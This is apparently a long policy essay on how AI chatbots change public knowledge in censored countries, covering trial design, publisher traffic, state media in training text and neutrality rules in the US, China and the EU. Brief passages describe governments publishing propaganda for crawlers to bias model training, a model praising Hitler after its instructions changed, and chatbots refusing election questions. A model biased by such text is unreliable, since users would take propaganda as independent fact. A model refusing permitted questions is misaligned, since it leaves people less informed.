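Such a trial should start in a country where state television dominates but using a foreign chatbot is legal. Researchers would recruit adults who don't already use one from the general population, not from universities or online panels. For two weeks before the trial, participants would record where they got their news. The researchers would then group them by whether they mainly watched state television, searched online or read the exile site, and randomize within each group. This would give each kind of user a suitable control group and avoid averaging large gains for some with losses for others.

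Researchers should use the ordinary commercial chatbot app and set it up in the national language. Testing a version with special instructions to discuss censored events would not measure the ordinary app's effect. The control group would get a gift of similar value, such as phone credit, and keep using its usual sources.

A chatbot study could add encouragement, as the Beijing study did. Every week, a random half of each group would receive a short message suggesting they look up something in the news. People with the chatbot could ask it, and the others would use their usual sources. If access changed knowledge only among people who got the message, low demand would be the likely obstacle. If it changed nothing even among people who asked the chatbot, the more likely problem would be the answers or people's distrust of them.

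After three and six months, participants would take a quiz without using the chatbot. It should cover events since the trial began, including some that state television reported and some that it didn't, along with false official claims and an invented event. Chen and Yang used a fictitious protest, the "Tomorrow Revolution", to identify students who claimed to have heard of everything. A second news diary would show whether chatbot users had stopped watching television or were using both.

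The researchers would also need to know what answers participants got from their own chatbots. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes a suitable method. In the last days before the 2026 American midterms, 160 people asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory of past conversations switched on and twice with it off. A similar check on a small group of volunteers would show whether answers from a blank test account are representative of those real users get.

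The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding an effect if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample. An offer also reaches people who never use it, which dilutes the effect. The table shows the consequences if take-up and dropout are the same as in Beijing, where 55% of students activated the software and 24% missed the final survey.

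| Effect on people who use the chatbot | People per group if everyone uses it | If 55% use it | Number to recruit, allowing for dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 (the covert effect in the American experiment) | 13,600 | 44,900 | 59,100 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 5,200 | 6,800 |
| 0.27 (the loss of news knowledge in Bosnia) | 220 | 710 | 940 |

Velez and colleagues used far fewer than 13,600 people per group. Their margin of error was less than half of what a simple comparison of 2,566 people would give, almost certainly because they knew participants' views on basic income beforehand and could adjust for them. The adjustment reduced the margin about as much as making the sample five times as large would have. It would also help in measuring long-standing attitudes, such as trust in the government, but much less in measuring knowledge of events that hadn't happened when the trial began. A trial designed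 to detect a difference of 0.1 on the quiz should therefore plan on close to the full 6,800 people per group, and on that number for each kind of user if it is meant to produce separate estimates.

That is a large trial, though the American Facebook experiment was larger. Participants may also tell each other what they learn. In Beijing, students were on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event if their roommate actively read foreign news and knew about it. Randomizing whole households would keep some of this information from reaching the control group, but would require a somewhat bigger sample.

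Protecting participants is harder than finding enough of them. Chen and Yang stored browsing records under participant numbers, concealed the universities' names and promised to erase the survey data if officials demanded it. They also ended recruitment early at one university because of political pressure. Chat logs are more dangerous than browsing records because people type their names, workplaces and opinions into them. A trial in a repressive country should not collect these logs and should rely on the quiz instead, even though the researchers would not know what most participants asked. The chatbot's developer would still have the conversations, so participants should know how to delete them and what a police officer could see on their phones.

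Researchers can also protect people's answers. Chen and Yang gave some students a list of statements, including one about completely trusting the central government, and asked only how many they agreed with. Other students saw the list without that statement, so the researchers could estimate how common trust was from the difference between the two groups' averages, without exposing any individual's answer. By this method, 69.7% did not completely trust the government, compared with 68.9% of students who were asked directly, so these students apparently felt safe enough to answer honestly in 2015. Researchers running a new trial would have to check this again before relying on direct questions about the police.

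*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists transparency, repeatability and verification as one of its five principles. Here that principle conflicts with safety, since detailed records of age, town and opinions could identify someone even without a name. The researchers could publish their plan, questions and analysis code, and let an outside team check the individual records on a secure computer abroad. If local advisers thought that just taking part could get people arrested, the trial should move to a safer country, even if its results would then be a less certain guide to places where the press is most tightly controlled.

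## From individual users to a whole country

Even a trial with thousands of people in each group would miss part of the effect on the country. It compares people who get the chatbot with people who don't, so it can't detect a change that affects both groups. If the exile site closed because too many readers had moved to chatbots, the control group would lose it too, and the chatbot might look better than before.

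The arithmetic therefore needs a second term:

country effect = share who use the AI × average effect on users + share who don't × average effect on non-users

In the earlier example, 10% of citizens gained 0.9 remembered facts each, for an average of 0.09 per citizen. That treated the second term, the loss to non-users, as zero. Suppose instead that the exile site loses readers to the chatbot, then donations, then reporters, and eventually reports six facts about the protest instead of nine. One non-user in ten reads the site and remembers a third of what it reports, so each of these readers loses one fact. That averages 0.1 facts per non-user, so the net change per citizen is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0, even though users are better informed on average.

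The second term can also be positive. If every user told one non-user one new fact, the average gain would rise from 0.09 to 0.19. No known study has measured this term for AI in any country, so the available evidence covers separate parts of the process.

### Readers and revenue

The cleanest test of whether AI answers take readers from websites comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group of them, the extension hid Google's AI summaries. When a search triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who had it hidden, so the summaries cut these clicks by 38%. Links inside the summaries did little to compensate, attracting only about 8% of all clicks. Participants found searching equally easy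 with and without the summaries, but Agarwal and Sen did not test what participants had learned.

Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that visits from search engines fell over two years by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones. The figures come from Chartbeat, a company that measures web traffic for publishers. ChatGPT sent publishers more than three times as many page views in December 2025 as a year earlier, but chatbots still accounted for less than 1% of the page views that came from other sites. Total page views fell by only about 6% between 2024 and 2025. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* calls this a normal fluctuation after a year with so many elections.

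It is unclear how much of the decline is due to AI. University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025. But in Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*, Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute doubts that AI summaries explain all of it, because Google has largely kept them off searches about hard news. Digiday reports that a survey of American publishers in May and June 2025 found a median fall of only 7% for news brands. Political reporting may therefore have lost fewer readers to the summaries than recipes or travel advice have.

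There is less evidence on revenue and jobs. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55%, but that fall began in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found no drop in newsroom hiring relative to other jobs at large newspaper publishers. Its main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google launched its AI summaries, so it can't rule out later cuts.

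An older case shows how a useful free service can leave a public less informed. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) studied Craigslist, a classified advertising website that spread across American counties between 1995 and 2009. Newspapers that lost advertising to it cut editorial staff, especially editors who covered politics. These newspapers then printed less political news and lost readers. The researchers also found that people did not make up for this with news from other sources, and that voting became more partisan. Even people who had never placed an advertisement on Craigslist lost coverage of their local politicians.

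The parallel with a controlled press is imperfect. State television in the invented country is publicly funded, so it can keep its reporters even if it loses viewers. An exile site funded by donations has little advertising revenue to lose, but its donors may leave if its readers do. None of the traffic figures separates independent outlets from state-controlled ones or isolates countries with little press freedom.

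Shared knowledge can also shrink without anyone losing money. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) reviews an economic model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. They do less of this work when they can ask an AI. If they cut back enough, society can get stuck with little shared knowledge, and over some range a more accurate AI leaves people worse off. Kallel cites a 25% fall in public contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, but argues that collapse isn't inevitable. News may be less vulnerable than programming advice, because someone who films police firing on a crowd usually wants other people to see it, even if they could ask a chatbot about it.

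### Which outlets the models can still learn from

Publishers can respond by using a small file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but the main AI companies generally respect these requests. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked about 4,000 sites and found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023.

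Blocking may also hurt publishers. Zhao and Berman estimate that visits to large news sites fell by about 7% in the six weeks after the sites blocked AI crawlers, perhaps because chatbots then mentioned them less often. Some publishers later lifted their blocks.

A government that publishes to spread its views has little reason to block access to what it publishes. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured the effect of this on the text available for training. They searched FineWeb, a large open collection of web pages, for outlets that a state owns, funds or heavily influences. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles in 114 languages. They used an existing database to separate outlets under editorial control from independent ones such as the BBC. The controlled outlets' share of the dataset's English pages rose from 39%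 in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

The 93% is a share of state media pages, not of all news or the whole web. The dataset leaves out private newspapers, and both kinds of state media together made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives shares of all English pages.

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State-controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
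| Independent state-funded outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets barely increased their share of English text, while independent outlets almost disappeared. Controlled outlets still made up about 60% of the group in mid-2024, and Li and colleagues attribute the jump after that to independent publishers opting out of crawling. The figures also depend on the labels. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and these class the American government's international broadcasters as controlled. With the 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share of the group rises from 33% to 82%.

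State media matter more in languages with little other text. They supply 17.8% of the collection's pages in Uyghur, 7.8% in Belarusian and 6.8% in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Controlled outlets account for 58.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur text. Some of that may come from Radio Free Asia, an American broadcaster that has reported in Uyghur on Chinese repression, so it may not all be Beijing's account.

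For Chinese, Li and colleagues found a state-media share of only 0.2%, but they counted pages on the outlets' own websites. Waight and colleagues looked for scripted text wherever it appeared and found it in 1.64% of Chinese documents. Counting by website therefore probably understates the state's contribution wherever other sites reprint official articles.

State media can also influence a model's answers through search. Li and colleagues asked four models from 2024 about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, in the languages of the countries that claim them. When the models could draw only on state media from the country whose language was used in the question, their answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. Articles from all the claimants together made the answers more consistent across languages, but also made them agree less with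 Wikipedia, which the test used as its standard of accuracy. Newer models may handle conflicting sources better.

Suppose the exile site in the invented country blocks the chatbot's crawlers to protect its readership, and the chatbot's answer then contains four facts instead of six. The average gap for the mostly television-watching users drops from +2.7 to +0.7. The site may keep its own readers, but its reporting no longer reaches people who would never have visited it.

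### One answer for everyone

Most chatbot users rely on a few models. According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, ChatGPT alone has roughly 900 million weekly users, and the leading companies train their models on similar text and hire from the same few thousand researchers. If these models give everyone similar answers, they could make people's beliefs more alike.

In *Pro-social media*, Matthews thinks this could repair some of the damage done by social media, which shows each person a different version of events, and compares chatbots to American television news in the 1960s, when three networks held almost the entire evening audience. After an immigration agent killed a driver in Minneapolis, users of the social network X asked Grok, which Elon Musk's company built, whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered that she hadn't, and many conservatives on the site were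 unhappy. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar replies.

The philosopher Dan Williams argues that the shared answer will also tend to be a good one. Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* quotes him calling language models "a technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts. Companies want to sell expert-level answers, and false or partisan ones could drive away customers and expose them to lawsuits. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Williams considers the argument highly speculative. He also accepts that experts are often wrong and that convergence could reduce the variety of ideas.

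Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026) uses tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society to test how popular chatbots respond to people with different views. Grok nudged conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left, but all of them pulled away from the extremes. They almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines.

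According to a critique in UnHerd (2026), the users were simulated by other language models, and Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's reply. This rule makes convergence almost inevitable. On a scale from −10 to 10, a chatbot that replies at −1 moves a user at 10 to 7.8 and a user at −10 to −8.2, which shrinks the distance between them by a fifth. Any reply less extreme than the user's opinion would bring that user closer to the centre.

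The critique goes too far in accusing Burn-Murdoch of ignoring chatbots' tendency to flatter. Burn-Murdoch reports that the pull towards the centre remained even when the chatbots knew a user's politics. That is useful evidence about chatbots' answers, but it doesn't show how far real people move. In the eight-week American experiment, hidden arguments hardly moved anyone, so a 20% shift from ordinary use seems unlikely.

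The case for convergence also depends on the baseline. Matthews and Williams compare chatbots with social media in democracies, where people disagree about basic facts. In the invented country, most people already get a single account from state television. A foreign chatbot would give them a second account and might increase disagreement, which would be an improvement if the first account was false. A government-controlled chatbot would probably repeat what state television says.

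Shared answers can also do harm that doesn't show up in a per-person average. Suppose a country has five newspapers, and each independently prints six of the ten facts about the protest. The chance that all five omit a particular fact is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the readers collectively know nearly all ten and can learn from each other what their own newspaper left out. If everyone switches to one chatbot that gives them all the same six facts, each person still knows six, but nobody knows the other four. Real newspapers copy each other and chatbots vary their replies, so the actual difference would be smaller.

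Having few models also makes control easier. In the interview with Truex, the censorship researcher Molly Roberts compared the present to the time when there were only a few television channels. Critics then thought the channels had too much power and could easily be co-opted. Roberts sees a similar weakness in China's domestic models, which the government can control. Jennifer Pan worries most about a future in which the same few models write much of what people read and also answer their questions about it.

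Grok's history suggests that an owner can't easily change a model's whole outlook. According to The Argument, xAI told Grok in 2025 to be less politically correct, and within days it was praising Hitler. The company reversed many of the changes, and Grok still scored as left-leaning in one later analysis. A censor's task is easier, because making a model avoid certain subjects doesn't require changing its outlook. Pan sees one limit on such control in China, where developers release the weights of many models, so skilled users can remove some political restrictions.

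Pan is less worried about a flood of AI-written propaganda, because people have no more time to read than before. In a real election, rival parties would all use AI to compete for the same attention, and their efforts could largely cancel out. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that multiply the effect of one persuasive message by the number of messages AI can write, though it is less reassuring in countries where the government has already removed the competition.

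### Publishing for models instead of readers

People have limited attention and aren't influenced by articles they never open, but a model can learn from pages that hardly anyone visits. A government can therefore hope that a model will pass on some of its propaganda even if few people read the original. Waight and colleagues conclude that this gives states a stronger incentive to control the media. Roberts told Truex that posts by China's paid online commentators may still matter because they could help train the next model, and that Russia has put up websites for crawlers to collect.

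Some governments already publish far more than their rivals. Li and colleagues compared state-controlled outlets and found 215,984 English articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. They sorted the facts in these articles into 1,476 topics, more than 1,100 of which contained facts only from Russian outlets. Where the two countries covered the same event, a Russian article might state that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian one that Russia annexed it. The comparison leaves out private newspapers and the foreign press, which models also learn from, so Ukraine's side is much better represented in training text than in these articles.

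Governments have an incentive to publish for models, but WorldStateMedia contains little sign that they are doing so on a large scale. The number of English pages from controlled outlets more than doubled around late 2016, six years before ChatGPT. Their share jumped again in 2024 and 2025 because the number of independent pages fell. However, the English data end in mid-2025 and cover only known state outlets, so covert sites such as the Pravda network wouldn't appear. The audit of that network did find that chatbots seldom endorsed its claims.

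If governments do succeed, the effects could also reach non-users, through lessons and news articles that other people write with chatbots.

### The moving baseline

All these changes affect R as well as A. The counterfactual for judging AI's whole effect on a country is the sources people would have had if AI had never arrived, but researchers can observe only today's sources, some of which AI has already changed. In the table, the chatbot still gives six facts, but the exile site gets worse and then closes, and its readers go back to state television.

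| What happens to the exile site | Gap for mostly television viewers | Gap for mostly exile-site readers |
|---|---|---|
| It still gives nine facts | 6 − 3.3 = +2.7 | 6 − 6.8 = −0.8 |
| It has lost reporters and gives six | 6 − 3.0 = +3.0 | 6 − 5.0 = +1.0 |
| It has closed | 6 − 2.6 = +3.4 | 6 − 2.6 = +3.4 |

If chatbots caused the exile site's decline, they also caused their own measured effect to change from a loss of 0.8 facts to an apparent gain of 3.4, though their answers did not improve. The last row correctly estimates what users would lose today without the chatbot, but an estimate of AI's effect on the country also has to count the loss of the site.

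AI can also raise the baseline. Roberts suggests that activists could use AI to search millions of government documents for evidence of corruption, work that once required an organisation. If the exile site did this and found a tenth fact, its readers would gain from AI without using a chatbot. But R would rise, so the chatbot would look worse compared with the improved site.

Using the media of 2022 as the baseline wouldn't solve the problem, because the press would have changed since then even without AI. The government might have closed a newspaper in 2024, or an exile site might have lost a foreign grant. A better method is to compare places that got a technology at different times. Gentzkow (2006) did this for American television in *Television and Voter Turnout* and found that its arrival coincided with sharp falls in newspaper reading, radio listening and political knowledge. He estimates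 that television accounts for between a quarter and a half of the decline in turnout since the 1950s. These results cover whole local populations, including people who didn't own a television. Comparing television with the newspapers that were left in 1970 would have missed much of this loss.

Researchers have used a similar method to study how AI affects a single source. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions before and after Google introduced its AI summaries. It estimates that the summaries reduced English Wikipedia's visits from search by about 100 million a month. Researchers could make the same comparison for political knowledge when a chatbot launches in some places before others, but there will be fewer such launches as AI spreads. They can still archive today's news bulletins, front pages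 and search results before these change more, though a baseline from 2026 would already reflect four years of ChatGPT use.

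## What each baseline implies for policy

Nobody yet knows how much chatbots change what a whole country knows, but governments, developers and donors are already making decisions about them. Those decisions depend on a baseline, even if it is unstated. A government that requires chatbots to be neutral relies on a fixed standard. A developer that delays a launch because its model does worse in Khmer than in English uses the language gap as its baseline. A donor who pays for chatbot access in a country with a controlled press assumes the chatbot is better than state television.

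### Requiring neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The models must also be nonpartisan, so developers may not intentionally build ideological judgments into the answers unless users ask for those judgments or can readily see them.

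These conditions would apply to different faults in the protest case. A developer who secretly instructed a model to take the ministry's side would break the rule against ideological judgments, but one whose model left out the hospital's count because censors had kept it out of the training text would not, since the omission was unintentional. The truthfulness condition might cover the omission, but an agency would need its own list of facts to notice it.

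The White House budget office's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turns the conditions into contract terms. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Agencies must ask every vendor for basic documents, such as a summary of the model's training and test scores. They may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests with paired political prompts, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules.

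The request for documents may be more useful than the definition of neutrality, because a buyer can learn that a developer altered a model for a foreign censor without first settling what a neutral answer would be. But vendors have to give this information only to the agency, so the public may not see it.

The definition has kept changing. The order's one example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, repeated that example in a draft contract clause in March 2026 and removed it in June, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The June draft still referred to "unbiased AI principles", and Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections to the draft, according to *Revised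 GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

The version that took effect on October 19 mostly drops that phrase (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. However, the government can test a model for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and suspend it at any time. A day later, the Pentagon's purchasing office issued a memo in which it called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied contract language for enforcing the original principles (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). A company selling one model to both the GSA and the Pentagon could therefore face two different descriptions of neutrality.

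China's rules cover every generative AI service that companies offer to the mainland public, not only those the state buys. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibit them from producing content that harms the nation's image. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must file details with the authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records 48 new services that completed the process in January and February 2026. If a foreign service doesn't comply, regulators can have it blocked.

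A Chinese national standard for generative AI has been in force since November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, including harm to the national image, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers need at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't comply just by having the model avoid politics. CSET cautions that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements.

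The standard describes accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception". If the invented country adopted that wording, and state television had falsely convinced most viewers that the crowd was armed, a model could raise its accuracy score by repeating that claim.

Whoever defines neutrality gains power over the answers a model gives. The American rules are far narrower than the Chinese ones, because a company can decline to sell to the government and citizens can use whatever model they like. But a clause that lets officials test for any factor they choose also lets them pressure a developer over answers they dislike. Developers might then change the public version of a model too, to avoid maintaining two versions.

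A government can reduce this danger by requiring tests that it does not write. It could oblige developers to publish their scores on several sets of questions from independent groups with different politics, and penalise them only for hiding or falsifying results. Slanted products would stay on the market, but buyers could see the slant. That seems an acceptable trade-off for keeping the definition away from whoever holds office. In a country whose government already controls the press, this rule would probably fail, because officials would choose the "independent" groups. Donors could do more there by paying people outside the country to document events and run the tests.

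### Requiring equal quality in every language

A government that adopts the English baseline would require developers to test a model in each language they offer. OMB's guidance notes that agencies will sometimes need benchmark scores that compare languages, while China's standard requires test questions in every language a service supports. But such a rule can spread censorship as well as accuracy, because a model can pass by refusing the same questions in every language.

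The main difficulty for developers is scoring the answers. Asking 200 questions five times each in 40 languages produces 40,000 answers. A company can generate these cheaply but can't easily find enough qualified people to read them. It could compare refusal rates and cited sources automatically, then pay local experts to check a sample that includes extra questions on subjects the national press can't cover.

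Finding a gap through testing doesn't remove its cause. In *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, Hendrix (2026) reports that the team behind the state-media study wants developers to pay closer attention to what ends up in their training text across languages. The Latvian company Tilde has already acted on a similar concern. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model that the company built to serve 34 European languages more equally. Tilde repeated text in the smaller languages up to 2.5 times and gave all the languages equal shares at the start and end of training. In human evaluations, the model made as few as a tenth of the language errors of leading alternatives.

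The team also filtered the Russian text to remove propaganda. It first used blacklists of websites linked to propaganda, including the kind of sites that Latvia's media regulator restricts. The remaining text still contained strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material, so the team used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by the words they contained, then deleted every group whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

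The filter selected documents by subject rather than accuracy. An exiled journalist's investigation of the killings in Bucha uses similar vocabulary to a state broadcaster's denial of them, so the program would tend to group them together and the team would delete both. The team would tend to delete first-hand accounts of gay life in Russia for the same reason. Because the team applied this step only to Russian text, the model has to learn about the war mainly from text in other languages.

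For a question about Bucha, that is probably an improvement, given how much Russian-language text repeats the Kremlin's account. But the five benchmarks that Bergmanis and colleagues used to evaluate the base model cover grammar, reading, reasoning and exam knowledge, so they don't measure whether the filter made answers about politics more accurate. The team could test this by training two small models, one with the deleted documents and one without, and asking both the same questions in Russian. It could also try a more precise filter that deletes only documents matching known state articles, as in the search by Waight and colleagues. That filter would miss propaganda with new wording but keep far more of the exiles' reporting.

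TildeOpen also illustrates the main objection to this baseline, that it imposes one language's outlook on speakers of others. If a developer treats English answers as correct, or removes what Russian writers say about their own history, people elsewhere will read about their country largely in foreigners' terms. The objection is serious, but it applies to treating English as the target. A developer could instead check the evidence wherever languages differ, then give every verified fact in every language, whichever language it came from.

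Under that rule, the national-language answer about the protest would include eight facts instead of six. If it contained a verified fact that the English answer lacked, the developer would have to add that fact to the English answer. Opinions and local advice, such as a vaccination schedule, could still differ between the two languages.

Donors can influence the supply of text. CSIS recommends more support for independent media in local languages, especially in authoritarian countries. It warns that recent American cuts affecting Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Radio Free Asia and Voice of America are likely to worsen pro-government slant in those languages. A donor who cares about future models should therefore count a local newsroom's articles as possible training text, even if few people read them on the newsroom's site.

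### Launching, blocking and refusing

If displaced sources are the baseline, a government should ask what a flawed chatbot's users would turn to instead before blocking it, and a developer should ask the same before withholding one.

The effect of a refusal also depends on where users would otherwise get their information. Google originally restricted what its Gemini chatbot would say about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. Such refusals can leave some users less informed, though companies tend to regard them as safe, and they are if judged by a count of false statements. If the chatbot in the invented country refused to discuss the protest, users who mostly watch television would go back to an average of 3.3 facts, a loss of 2.7, while those who mostly read the exile site would gain 0.8. The developer usually can't tell which kind of user is asking, but it could help both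 by having the chatbot answer and link to the exile site.

In a country with poor media, a developer can make a good case for launching a model that omits some information, but a much weaker case for one that gives false information. CSIS describes a study in which a language model gave people incorrect information. The share willing to answer "I don't know" dropped from 44% to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence nearly doubled. People who would otherwise have had no opinion were worse off with the chatbot.

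A narrower product can avoid some of this risk. Before Nigeria's 2023 election, the civil society group Yiaga Africa built a chatbot that told voters where their polling stations were, because many stations were new or had recently moved. Donors can check such a tool's answers against an official list. They can also estimate its benefit fairly easily, since the alternative was often an outdated address.

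### The problem of the low bar

If a chatbot only has to beat what people would otherwise have read or watched, then the worse a country's media, the lower the baseline, so successful censorship can be used to justify more of it. Suppose the ministry asks the developer to remove two of the six facts in the chatbot's answer. Four facts still exceed the baseline of 3.3, so the developer could agree and continue to report that the chatbot improves the information environment. If state television then ignored the protest altogether, the baseline would fall to 1.9, and the developer could remove two more facts and still report an improvement.

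One remedy is to keep the baseline from falling. If researchers measured the alternatives at 3.3 last year, the developer should still have to beat 3.3 this year, whatever the government has since done to its broadcaster. That would rule out the cut to two facts, but not the earlier cut to four.

The comparison therefore also needs a fixed minimum, which should be a standard of honesty rather than a number of facts. The chatbot must not state as fact something that good evidence contradicts, and it must tell users when a legal or official demand has removed something from the answer. A developer can meet both conditions even in a poorly documented language. A minimum of eight facts would keep the six-fact chatbot from viewers who would otherwise get two facts from television, and models might never reach it in languages with little independent text.

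| Answer about the protest | Facts given | Gap against 3.3 | Comparison alone | Comparison and minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer, with the death toll credited to the ministry | 6 | +2.7 | Launch | Launch |
| Two facts removed at the ministry's request, with a notice | 4 | +0.7 | Launch | Launch |
| Two facts removed at the ministry's request, without a notice | 4 | +0.7 | Launch | Fix first |
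| Original answer, plus a statement that the crowd was armed | 6 | +2.7 | Launch | Fix first |

One drawback of the minimum is that television viewers go without the six facts in the last row's answer while the developer fixes it, and they still hear from state television that the crowd was armed. But a falsehood can do more damage coming from a chatbot than from the evening news, because viewers know who runs state television. In a passage that Hendrix quotes, Waight and colleagues warn that a language model "severs information and opinion from their source". A viewer who also hears the ministry's claim from a foreign chatbot may take it as independent confirmation. The drawback is also limited, because the developer only has to correct that statement or have the model decline that one question, and can leave the rest of the product running.

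### Which baseline the Digital Services Act implies

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the act. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, well above the threshold of 45 million. It is the first AI chatbot to fall under the law (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). By January 2027, OpenAI must comply with duties that include assessing risks to elections and fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

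It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT is covered by its designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web, but many conversations involve no search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the ordinary chat function could still fall within the required risk assessment as a "related system". Whether it does would matter when a user asks about a massacre 30 years ago, because a model can answer from its training. A question about last week's protest would usually require a search, so the DSA duties would apply either way.

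The act doesn't name a baseline. Its risk assessments cover negative effects on civic discourse, elections and other public interests. An effect is a difference from what would otherwise have happened, which suggests comparing ChatGPT with the sources it displaces. But the risks have to come from the service's design or functioning, which suggests comparing ChatGPT with a better-designed version of itself. If a change to the search ranking would stop ChatGPT from relying on state-controlled sites, the present ranking is a risk even if users would have found worse sources on their own.

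Under the act, companies must also assess harms, with no obvious place to weigh benefits against them. In the invented country, a company therefore could not use an average gain of 2.7 facts to offset the loss of three facts for each exile-site reader. This makes the duty a useful check on averages and partly protects it from the low-bar problem. But a company that worries mainly about harm from its answers may refuse political questions, so the Commission should insist that the assessment cover refusals and where people turn for information instead.

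Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that media pluralism is its own risk category, so OpenAI's assessment should also cover how its choice of sources affects publishers. The assessment would then consider people who never use ChatGPT but depend on outlets that lose readers to it. Vetted researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take clicks from news sites. Data on what people ask and which links they open could also replace some of the guesswork about which sources ChatGPT displaces.

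### What developers promise

Developers publish their own rules, and most of them describe some form of neutrality. Metaxa and Engler compare four companies.

| Developer | Approach to political answers |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Political even-handedness", with a test that anyone can run |
| OpenAI | No political bias in any direction, mainly through "objectivity" |
| Meta | Models that can explain both sides of a contentious issue |
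| Google | Restricted answers about some 2024 elections; more recently, both sides |

These approaches would probably lead to similar answers about the schools budget, but they could easily lead to different answers about whether the crowd was armed. Taken literally, Meta's goal would have the AI present the ministry's claim alongside the protesters' denial, while an AI aiming for objectivity would favour the video. None of the four aims refers to what the user would otherwise have read.

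Local law makes these promises harder to keep. OpenAI's policy on localization, which means adapting a product to a particular country, allows changes of language and tone but not of "the substance or balance of facts presented". This is close to the language baseline, and it applies to every country. However, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for model behavior, makes an exception for legal compliance. Under the localization policy, when the law requires an omission, OpenAI promises to say in each response what type of information was removed and why, but not to reveal the information itself. It also promises to identify anything it has added.

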